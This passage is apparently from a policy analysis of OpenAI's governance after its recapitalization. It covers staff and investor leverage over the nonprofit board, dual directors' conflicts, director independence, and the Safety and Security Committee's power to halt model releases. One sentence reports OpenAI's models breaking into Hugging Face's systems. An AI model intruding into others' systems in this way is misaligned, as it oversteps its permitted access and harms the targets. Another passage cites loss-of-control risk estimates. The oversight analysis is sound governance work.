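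The timing supports this view. The directors said on Sunday that they stood by their decision, then reversed it on Tuesday. The letter and Sutskever's change of sides came in between. None of the testimony describes new evidence that cleared Altman.

Another explanation is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. They had no successor committed to the job, gave their main investor a few minutes' warning and told the public almost nothing. Sutskever himself said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. If so, a board that first investigated the complaints, secured a willing successor and published its evidence could win the same dispute.

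Better preparation might not have changed the outcome. It would have taken time and involved more people, and Sutskever kept the discussions secret because he expected Altman to stop them. More notice might have helped Altman organize his return sooner. A lack of information also doesn't easily explain Murati's conduct, since she knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and signed the letter first. Still, bad preparation must have lost the directors some support. Shear wanted evidence that they did not give him, and employees who had read only one vague sentence had little reason to side with them.

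The last explanation is that the directors were wrong about Altman and the staff rightly corrected them. The hearsay in the memo, Sutskever's regret and WilmerHale's finding that the conduct did not require removal all support this. If it is correct, the episode is much less worrying for the nonprofit's control, because it implies that staff and investors would accept the dismissal of a chief executive who deserved it.

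The reversal did not depend on whether the dismissal was justified. Most of the people who signed the letter threatening to resign had not seen the memo, and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in keeping the team together. The published summary of the later review leaves open whether the dismissal was a good decision. Later testimony from Murati and McCauley makes the directors' distrust look better founded than it did in 2023. The combination of a mass resignation threat and an outside offer could have defeated the directors even if they were right about Altman.

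The evidence best fits a combination of the first two explanations. The staff and Microsoft could make the dismissal unworkable, and the directors' poor preparation made that easier. A single case can't show whether a well-prepared board would have succeeded, but it does show that a legal majority was not enough to make the dismissal last.

A future dispute may also never lead to a dismissal. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal because the new directors are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. That forecast depends on what the present directors want, and it would hold even if the staff had no power to resist them.

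## Can staff and investors still force the board to back down?

The old board gave way in 2023 because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Any board can face the same problem if its business depends on people and contracts. The Foundation's board can replace the company's directors and the Committee can halt a product, but neither can make engineers stay or investors put in more money. If enough of them can leave and take the company's value with them, directors may give way even when they are sure they are right.

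### How large an exit threat has to be

A made-up example shows when it makes sense for the board to back down. Suppose the directors care about the company's capacity, meaning how much of its research and business remains, and its fidelity, meaning how closely it follows the mission. Capacity starts at 1, and fidelity ranges from 0 to 1. The directors multiply the two because the company is useless to the mission if either is zero.

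Under the present chief executive, fidelity is 0.5, so the company is worth 0.5 to the mission. A new chief executive would raise fidelity to 0.8, but a fraction f of the capacity would leave in protest. The dismissal pays only if

0.8(1 − f) > 0.5

which means that f must stay below 37.5 percent.

How much loss the directors could accept depends on how bad they think things are. They could accept losing up to 75 percent of the company's capacity if a dismissal would raise fidelity from 0.2 to 0.8, but only about 17 percent if it would raise fidelity from 0.5 to 0.6. Staff who threaten to leave are therefore more likely to save a mediocre chief executive than a terrible one.

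Directors also have to guess how many employees would carry out a threat to leave. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed the 2023 letter when Fortune reported on it, but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than leaving. Using the example's numbers, and if all employees counted equally towards capacity, the dismissal would still have been worthwhile if fewer than about two in five of the signatories had left. Microsoft was ready to match their pay and unvested shares, which made it much riskier to count on so few leaving.

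The engineers who leave would go on working somewhere, so the example is too simple in treating everything that leaves as lost to the mission. If their work elsewhere has a fidelity of 0.2, the condition becomes 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f > 0.5, and the limit rises to 50 percent. If the new employer would put their work to harmful use, worth −0.2, the limit falls to 30 percent. This is why it mattered that Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who testified about signing the letter, expected Microsoft to care even less about safety than OpenAI did.

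A failed dismissal can also leave things worse than before. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), argues that this happened at OpenAI. The paper uses the term "double trouble" for directors who harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Altman returned, while Sutskever and Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

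Suppose that in the example a successful dismissal reduces capacity by 20 percent, and a failed one lowers fidelity to 0.4. The directors should then try a dismissal only if they think its chance of success is above about 42 percent.

Fried and Reiter make a stronger case about the danger to investors than about the damage to safety. Murati told the court that her complaints about Altman concerned management, so her departure is weak evidence that OpenAI lost its most cautious people. Fried and Reiter also accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety. But their general point holds, because people who back a failed dismissal tend to lose influence afterwards.

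### What staff would lose by leaving

Before the recapitalization, employees and investors could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Staff now hold ordinary shares with no such limit. OpenAI says one purpose of the change is to help it "attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission". Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* article that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission.

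Larger holdings give staff more reason to fight any decision that would lower the value of their shares, but they also make resigning more expensive, because people who leave usually forfeit their unvested shares. A rival that wanted to hire everyone would have to compensate them for that loss. Microsoft put the cost at about $25 billion in 2023, when OpenAI's reported valuation was about $86 billion. At the same proportion of OpenAI's June 2026 value of $852 billion, the cost would be about $250 billion. This estimate is crude, since the company now has thousands of employees and their combined stake may have changed, but few employers could pay anything close to it.

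Share sales complicate employees' leverage over the board. Employees who have already sold some shares to outside investors can afford to leave, while those still waiting to sell have a strong reason to avoid a crisis before then. The planned public offering would eventually let most of them sell, which would make it easier for those who have become rich to resign and give them less financial reason to defend the company.

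Staff also have more places to go. Fried and Reiter name Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX/xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as competitors that are catching up with OpenAI or may have overtaken it. They expect directors to hesitate before stopping a project if its engineers could take it to one of these competitors or start their own company. New companies also have trouble keeping staff. Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, was worth $12 billion and had suffered a wave of departures by January 2026, according to an article that Fried and Reiter cite.

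When staff can choose from many employers, each person can leave more easily, but it is harder for them all to leave together. In 2023 one company offered jobs to the whole staff, and Altman was going there too. Without a shared destination, a future board might lose its best engineers steadily over several months, with no staff letter to answer and no leader to bargain with. The directors would face less pressure in any one week, but the losses would be harder to reverse than in 2023, when almost no one had left before Altman came back.

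The company's rules now favour a chief executive who has the staff's support. Dismissing him now seems to take two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks reports that Schizer therefore concluded Altman needs only two other directors on his side to stay. He may need three, because the board had six non-employee directors at the time and dismissal would have taken four votes. Either way, a threat by the staff would have to sway only a minority of directors. Replacing directors who were reluctant to dismiss him would take time, whereas the staff needed only a few days to organize in 2023.

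### What investors can refuse

Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they helped bring about the recapitalization by attaching conditions to tens of billions of dollars in funding. The Japanese investment group SoftBank tied new funding to replacing the capped-profit company, according to Fried and Reiter. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) adds that the round SoftBank led required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, while an earlier round allowed two years.

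Financial pressure got investors shares without a profit cap, but it did not end the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, because the attorneys general resisted the part of the plan that would have freed the company from the nonprofit.

Investors have the most leverage of this kind just before they pay. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and investors who have already paid cannot simply ask for their money back. Investors who pay in stages keep more influence. Fried and Reiter cite Gad Weiss, who argues that venture capital firms can use staged payments to press a start-up to give safety a lower priority.

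OpenAI will need more money. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the company committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. That commitment would remain if the Committee delayed a model, so a long delay could force OpenAI to ask investors for more money at a bad moment. The same deal reduced its dependence on Microsoft in one respect, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI can now look to other suppliers, so a single supplier is less able to stop its work by refusing to serve it.

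After a public offering, the company could raise money from many buyers without satisfying one lead investor's conditions. But the share price would react within minutes to news of a halted release or a dismissed chief executive, and employees would see the effect in their own savings.

### The shareholders' vote

Shareholders' one formal power against the board is a two-thirds vote to remove directors, under Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which means at most two directors on a board of seven and three on a board of nine.

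Readers of the certificate disagree about whose votes count towards the two-thirds needed for a removal. Not For Private Gain describes a vote of the company's shareholders in general, and says the Foundation's 26 percent stake makes a removal harder. If that is right and the Foundation votes against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares must be voted in favor (66.7 ÷ 74). Fried and Reiter cite the same article of the certificate but count only the shares that the Foundation does not hold, so two-thirds of those shares would be enough, whatever the size of the Foundation's stake.

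The difference matters more as the Foundation's percentage falls. If the $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion raised in March 2026, the new investors own about 14.3 percent of the company, and every earlier holding shrank by that proportion. The Foundation's stake would then have fallen from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent, assuming the company issued no other shares. The table shows what percentage of the other shareholders' votes is needed to remove a director whom the Foundation supports.

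| Foundation's stake | If all shares count | If only the others' shares count |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent (October 2025) | 90 percent | 67 percent |
| 22.3 percent (estimate after March 2026) | 86 percent | 67 percent |
| 15 percent (hypothetical) | 78 percent | 67 percent |

A political proposal could lower the Foundation's stake further. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their shares, but has not said whether it would issue new shares or the shares would come from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation gave up 5 percentage points of its 22.3 percent stake, the 86 percent in the table would fall to about 81.

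Fried and Reiter's reading fits the rest of the certificate better. They point out that even one share of Class N stock gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in any election of directors. If those votes also counted when shareholders tried to remove a director, the other shareholders could never reach two-thirds and the rule would be pointless. The count must therefore leave out the Foundation's Class N votes. This argument does not settle whether the count also leaves out the Foundation's ordinary shares.

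Microsoft's stake matters on both readings. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, or 36 percent of the shares outside the Foundation, so nobody could have assembled two-thirds of those shares without it. If Microsoft bought nothing in the March round, its portion of those shares has fallen to about 30 percent. The other shareholders outside the Foundation could then remove a director without Microsoft, but only if holders of about 95 percent of their shares voted together. If all shares count, they still could not do it without Microsoft. These figures assume one vote per ordinary share.

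Even a successful shareholder vote to remove a director might achieve little. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately replace the director with a person of its choice. Not For Private Gain, however, warns that shareholders could remove the directors they consider too devoted to the mission. That concern is reasonable, since individual directors may not want to lose their seats publicly. But the vote affects only the company's board. A removed director who also sat on the Foundation's board would stay on it, could vote on the replacement, and would no longer owe the company's shareholders a director's duties.

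Shareholders could also sue, but their chances are poor. Until the company lists its shares, only holders of at least 2 percent, worth about $17 billion at an $852 billion valuation, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. On safety and security, the company's certificate of incorporation also requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests and frees them from liability for doing so.

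Investors who want a stronger vote would need the Foundation's written approval, which the California Attorney General's memorandum requires for most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. An investor could still make that approval a condition of the next large round, as SoftBank did with removing the profit cap. A shortage of money is therefore a greater danger to the Foundation's control than the vote shareholders already have.

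### Delaying a model

All of this applies most clearly to the dismissal of a popular chief executive. Most of what the Foundation might do to restrain the company is less dramatic. For example, Kolter testified that the Committee's two formal requests to delay a model met no pushback.

A delay would probably meet less resistance than a leader's dismissal. Staff keep their jobs and their shares continue to vest. They have no dismissed leader to rally around, and they may not even know that the Committee caused the delay. An engineer who resigned to release the model sooner would usually have to rebuild it elsewhere, since the company owns the work. Microsoft is a partial exception because, according to Transformer, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's pre-release research until 2030 or until OpenAI achieves AGI, whichever comes first.

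The gain from a delay is also smaller, so the directors can tolerate less harm to the company. In the toy example, a delay that raises fidelity from 0.5 to 0.55 is worthwhile only if the company loses less than about 9 percent of its capacity. Few people would resign over a release that slipped by a month, so the Committee could probably stay within that limit. Doing so would get harder if it delayed one model after another.

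Cancelling a model or closing a line of research would be more like dismissing a chief executive. Fried and Reiter warn that engineers can continue abandoned projects at a rival. They add that a careful company achieves little by giving up a profitable opportunity when less careful competitors rush to take it. Directors who sincerely care about the mission may find this argument persuasive, so it can weaken a board without any threat from staff or investors.

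A competitor having a similar model does not justify every release, because a dangerous model can still do harm, and a few months' delay can give the company time to fix a fault that the competitor has not noticed. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the Committee can win such a delay. He described no permanent cancellation, so his testimony doesn't show whether the Committee could win one, which would be harder.

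Fried and Reiter note that many AI projects raise some safety or security issue, which might give the Committee a veto over much of what the company does. If it used its veto that widely, staff and investors would have far more reason to resist than they have had so far.

### Staff who want more caution

Staff threats to leave are dangerous to the Foundation only if staff want the company to move faster than the board does, and many of them may not. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

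The letter is limited evidence about OpenAI's board. Its signatories came from across the AI industry, and they wanted governments to act, which is easier to support than delaying one's own product while rivals carry on. They also did not promise to resign. Still, the letter is some evidence that a board could slow the company down without its whole staff revolting.

Former employees such as Hedley have helped to strengthen the Foundation's position, and Not For Private Gain thanked other former employees for helping to improve the final deal. They did this by persuading the attorneys general, who had legal power over the nonprofit, without needing to threaten the company's business.

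Current employees who want more caution have less leverage if their only option is to leave. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment reports significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, and says the head of safety systems announced his departure days before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A few such resignations hardly affect the company's revenue, so they worry investors much less than losing the engineers who train its models would. They may still seriously damage the mission. In the toy example, a fall in fidelity from 0.5 to 0.4 is as bad as losing a fifth of the company's capacity.

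These employees would be more useful to the Foundation as allies inside the company. If the Committee halted a model and published its reasons, staff who shared the concern could tell their colleagues, and fewer people would join a protest. The 2023 directors never tested how much support they could get this way.

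## How independent are the Foundation's directors from the company?

Support from staff would help the Foundation restrain the company only if its board wanted to. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so when they review what the company has done, they are judging decisions they took part in.

### Who sits on the two boards

Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The last column of the table lists the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain alleged in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined.

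| Director | Main role | Vote on the company's board | Alleged commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, a software company | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer |
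| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Yes | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | None |
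| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No | Joined after the list |

The Foundation's board has changed several times since the recapitalization. In October 2025 it had nine directors, including Larry Summers, whom OpenAI then called independent, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Summers had left by June 2026. Vélez and Vince joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company in July, and Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. On November 23, 2026, the Danish version of the Foundation's news page, *Nyheder*, showed no later appointments or departures. Only D'Angelo remains of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

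### Two duties in one person

A dual director owes one fiduciary duty to the Foundation and another to the company. These duties can conflict even over staffing. Suppose the Committee wants 20 of the company's engineers to check new models. As a Foundation director, the dual director should ask for as many engineers as the mission requires, because the company has promised the Foundation free staff. As a company director, the same person should ask what this would cost and which products would be delayed. If the two sides disagree, the Foundation's board decides, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company.

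Delaware law lets the same people serve as directors of a parent and its subsidiary, but they owe their full duty to each corporation. The Delaware Supreme Court held this in the leading case, *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate that owned just over half of UOP, wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to calculate that the purchase would be good for Signal even at $24 a share. They did not tell UOP's outside directors, and Signal paid $21. The court found this unfair.

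The court also said that such conflicts can be handled either by dual directors taking no part in the matter or by a committee of outside directors negotiating for the corporation. Delaware law is more lenient when a parent owns the whole subsidiary, because the subsidiary's directors may then serve the parent's interests. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, so its dual directors cannot rely on that exception.

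In *Weinberger*, the court protected a subsidiary's minority shareholders from its parent. Critics of OpenAI fear the opposite, that dual directors will favour the company's investors at the charity's expense. The duty covers that case too, but the Foundation's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", who are harder to organize than shareholders who know who they are and can hire lawyers. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the state's attorney general as the beneficiaries' representative.

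The two duties should not conflict on safety and security, because the mission-only rule also applies to the company's directors. The conflict is sharper over issues like fundraising, prices, lobbying and the terms of a public share offering. It also affects how directors classify borderline questions, because once they call something a safety issue, they no longer consider shareholders' interests.

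Paragraph 21 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation to give dual directors yearly training in the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach the course, so a company employee helps explain to the charity's directors what they owe the charity. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Without one, dual directors unsure whether a company proposal hurts the Foundation would have to ask the company's lawyers.

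At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor, who is a director of both the Foundation and the company, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the oversight role the Foundation accepted in the state agreements. The remark is weak evidence, because the question was about researchers, and the Foundation can oversee the company's research without employing its own. But Taylor chairs the board that is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, and he described safety as the company's job.

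### The commercial ties

Not For Private Gain alleges that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The evidence is strongest for Vélez and Vince, because OpenAI has published profiles of their banks, Nubank and BNY, as customers. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of their appointment confirms their jobs but does not mention that their banks buy from OpenAI. For the other four, Not For Private Gain relies on *The OpenAI Files*, a dossier from two campaign groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project. Those claims are best read as allegations by opponents, although nobody disputes that Taylor runs Sierra or that D'Angelo runs Quora.

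The ties also differ in kind. Sierra and Poe depend on AI models for their products, so a delayed model or a price rise could directly affect a business that a director runs. A large bank buys software from hundreds of suppliers, so losing one would rarely matter much to its chief executive. Ogunlesi's fund would gain from rising demand for data centres, whether or not OpenAI caused it. Altman's investments raise a different problem, because OpenAI, which he leads, does business with firms he partly owns. Not For Private Gain gives no figures for what the customers pay, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given tie is large enough to influence a vote.

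A director with ties to the company isn't necessarily lenient toward it. A bank, for example, has good reason to want models that don't leak secrets or break into computer systems, and might welcome a delay to fix such a fault. D'Angelo, who is on the campaigners' list, was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman. He is the only current director known to have opposed the company's leadership on a major issue.

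The ties matter more when taken together, because each of the six would probably gain from a faster-growing OpenAI or a larger AI industry, and none would obviously gain from slower growth in either. Even honest directors can find the case for growth easier to believe when their own businesses depend on it.

### Who decides that a director is independent

On its structure page, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, which it defines as directors who are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

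The same sentence leaves that judgment to the company's board, so the directors decide whether their colleagues, and presumably they themselves, are independent. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained what standard the board applies. If only employment disqualified a director, eight of the company's nine directors would be independent. If all six alleged ties did, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be, two short of a majority. Most sensible standards would fall between these, since a bank's software contract is a weaker reason to exclude someone than a business built on OpenAI's models.

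A public share offering would subject OpenAI to a stock exchange's independence rules, but these are not demanding. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, does not count a director as independent if they work for a firm whose yearly dealings with the listed company exceed $1 million or 2 percent of the firm's revenue, whichever is larger. For a bank the size of BNY, that limit is several hundred million dollars. The exchange also exempts a company from needing an independent majority if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. Class N stock gives the Foundation those votes, so OpenAI could claim the exemption, and its promise to California might then be the only rule requiring an independent majority.

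The Foundation also needs its directors to be independent in a different sense. A company wants outside directors who can judge its managers, but the Foundation needs directors who can judge the company, including its board's decisions. Desmond-Hellmann has no alleged tie and no job at OpenAI, so she passes any ordinary test of independence, yet as a Foundation director she reviews the work of the company's board, on which she also sits. The memorandum sets no independence standard for the Foundation's board as a whole and requires only that the Committee's chair and one other director stay off the company's board.

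### The promise of a second separate director

OpenAI promised to appoint that second director within a year of the recapitalization, by October 28, 2026. The published versions of the promise differ. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director", besides the Committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's announcement says only that the nonprofit's board will have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI's structure page said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation.

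Christiano joined in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment meets the promise as Delaware announced it. It is harder to square with California's version, because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. "Current" most naturally means a person in office at that time, and OpenAI's word "transition" supports this, since a new director has no earlier role to transition from. On that reading, OpenAI should have taken an existing director off the company's board, but no dual director has left that board to serve only the Foundation.

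The clause can also be read more loosely, because by the deadline Christiano was a current Foundation director who served only on that board. Not For Private Gain seems to have read it this way even before he joined. Its September assessment omitted the word "current" and complained that the two directors added in July had joined both boards, which would not matter if new directors could not count. It also urged OpenAI to name someone with expertise in safety oversight. *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the deadline, likewise graded nonprofit control as meeting the minimum requirements.

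The OpenAI Foundation's announcement presents Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments made to the two attorneys general, whom it credits with improving the governance framework, but it does not say whether the appointment fulfils the promise. It quotes Taylor and Christiano but neither attorney general. If California insisted on the literal wording, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under the memorandum. But the state would have little reason to sue over one word when the Foundation had gained a director with Christiano's qualifications.

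### Christiano's own independence

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a post he still holds. He takes no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

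In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 percent within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He says joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

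Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, questioned him about his past ties in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He replied that he holds no OpenAI shares and held none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he had not discussed publicly before. Commenters said the agreement included a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from such promises, so the agreement probably restricts him little today. One commenter had doubted that he would speak out as a director because of his long silence about the agreement, but found his explanation reasonable.

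The harshest critic in the discussion wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with low integrity. Another commenter thought the new director had already softened his tone because of his position. A third defended his appointment and trusted him to resign, and say why, if the job proved useless. He therefore has more reason than most of his colleagues to oppose the company when safety is at stake, and he has no shares to lose by doing so. However, he gives up some of his freedom to criticize the company from outside.

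### What two votes out of eleven can do

When everyone votes, a majority of the Foundation's board is six, so if Kolter and Christiano agree, they need the votes of four of the nine dual directors. The table shows how that number has changed, and its last two rows are hypothetical.

| Time | Foundation's directors | Serving only the Foundation | Dual directors needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
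| October 2025 | 9 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 1 | 4 of 7 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 1 | 5 of 9 |
| Since Christiano joined | 11 | 2 | 4 of 9 |
| If a dual director had left the company's board and Christiano had not joined | 10 | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| If both had happened | 11 | 3 | 3 of 8 |

Fulfilling California's promise literally, by moving an existing director, would thus have made little difference to the voting arithmetic. The two separate directors would have needed four of eight votes, which is slightly harder than four of nine. The July appointments mattered about as much as Christiano's, in the opposite direction.

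How much Christiano's vote matters depends on how likely the nine dual directors are to oppose the company. If Kolter and Christiano were certain to oppose it on some question, and each dual director had an independent 30 percent chance of doing so, Christiano's vote would raise the chance of a majority against the company from about 10 percent to about 27 percent. If each dual director had only a 10 percent chance of opposing it, his vote would raise the chance of a majority from about 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent. Directors also discuss questions before they vote and often vote the same way, so Christiano may have more influence by persuading colleagues than by voting.

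Five of the eleven directors have no alleged ties: Kolter, Christiano, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. They are one vote short of a majority, so any majority against the company needs at least one of the other six. If Vélez and Vince had not joined, these five would have been a majority of a nine-member board.

Having the dual directors step aside, as *Weinberger* suggests, would not be enough by itself. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the whole board must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present must approve any action. Kolter and Christiano could not pass a measure with their two votes while their nine colleagues abstained. The board would first have to give the two of them the power to decide as a committee, and dual directors would have to vote for that. The Committee already has such power over safety, but on other conflicts, such as the terms of a share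 offering, Kolter and Christiano would need their colleagues' consent.

Kolter and Christiano, the two directors most likely to act on safety alone, have no vote on the company's board. This matters most in decisions about whether to keep the chief executive. If David Schizer's account of the bylaws is right, dismissing Altman now takes the votes of six of the company's eight non-employee directors, so three of them could keep him in office. Kolter and Christiano could take part only through the Foundation, by helping to replace those three.

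### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI says that it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. Its history lends the first reason some support. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, blame the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit at OpenAI for friction on the board and for the events of 2023. But the old structure had no second board, and the dispute was between the directors and the chief executive. Sharing directors prevents a repeat only if the directors become less willing to disagree.

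Overlapping boards are also common in corporate groups, where parents routinely put their own people on their subsidiaries' boards. But an ordinary parent and its subsidiary are both run for profit, so a shared director has little to reconcile. At OpenAI, the parent is a charity, and other investors own most of the subsidiary. The only dual director with a full-time job at OpenAI is the subsidiary's chief executive, not an executive of the parent, so he has a vote on the board that oversees him.

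A stronger argument for sharing directors is that they bring knowledge. A Foundation director who attends the company's board meetings hears about plans early and can question the executives in person. But Kolter, who isn't a director of the company, has the right to attend all its board and committee meetings, and the memorandum entitles him to all the information the board regularly receives. The Foundation could give all its directors observer seats and fill the company's board seats with other people. It would lose little knowledge, though it would have to recruit nine more directors who understood the business and took the mission seriously.

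The best argument for overlap between the two boards is that it can help the Foundation control the company. Everyone who votes on the company's board also owes a duty to the mission, which would not be true of ordinary business people. A Foundation majority that wanted to slow the company could do so through the company's board without first removing anyone. A separate board could resist the Foundation for weeks, giving staff and investors time to organize.

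That defence depends on the directors thinking of themselves first as trustees of a charity, and recent appointments are mixed evidence that they do. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for public investors. The Foundation also cited their philanthropy, and Vince, a former chief risk officer at a bank, may be good at asking what could go wrong. Still, directors whose experience suits a stock market listing now hold two of the eleven votes on any approval the listing needs from the charity.

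## What can the Safety and Security Committee stop, and what has it stopped?

The nine directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's full board, but the smaller Safety and Security Committee handles safety. It can halt the release of a model, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. It is the only part of the nonprofit known to have slowed the company since 2023.

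### How the Committee got its powers

The Committee began as an advisory group that included some of the people whose work it reviewed. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, as the company began training a new model. Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Its other members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reports. Altman therefore helped lead a 90-day review of safety practices for which he was responsible as chief executive.

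The board adopted the review's recommendation to make the Committee independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. None of the four worked for OpenAI. Executives would brief the Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the Committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

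That wording left some doubt about whether the Committee could act alone, but the state agreements removed most of it. Under paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Committee oversees and reviews the company's safety and security practices and has the contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area. Paragraph 11 lets it require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

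The last part of paragraph 11 matters because the thresholds cover only extreme dangers. OpenAI sets them to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that encouraged some users to hurt themselves might never cross such a threshold, but the Committee could still stop it if the problem counts as a safety and security issue. The mission-only rule would then apply to the Committee's decision.

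### How a model reaches release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

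A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that explains how severe harm could happen and which protections would prevent it. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
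4. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
5. The Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Everyone who acts before the fifth step answers to the chief executive. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The Committee is therefore the first body in the process whose members management does not choose.

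The framework does not require the Committee's approval before a release, but OpenAI seems to be stricter in practice. Testifying in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter spoke of asking for data "prior to final review", which suggests that the Committee normally reviews important models before release and that the company waits for the review.

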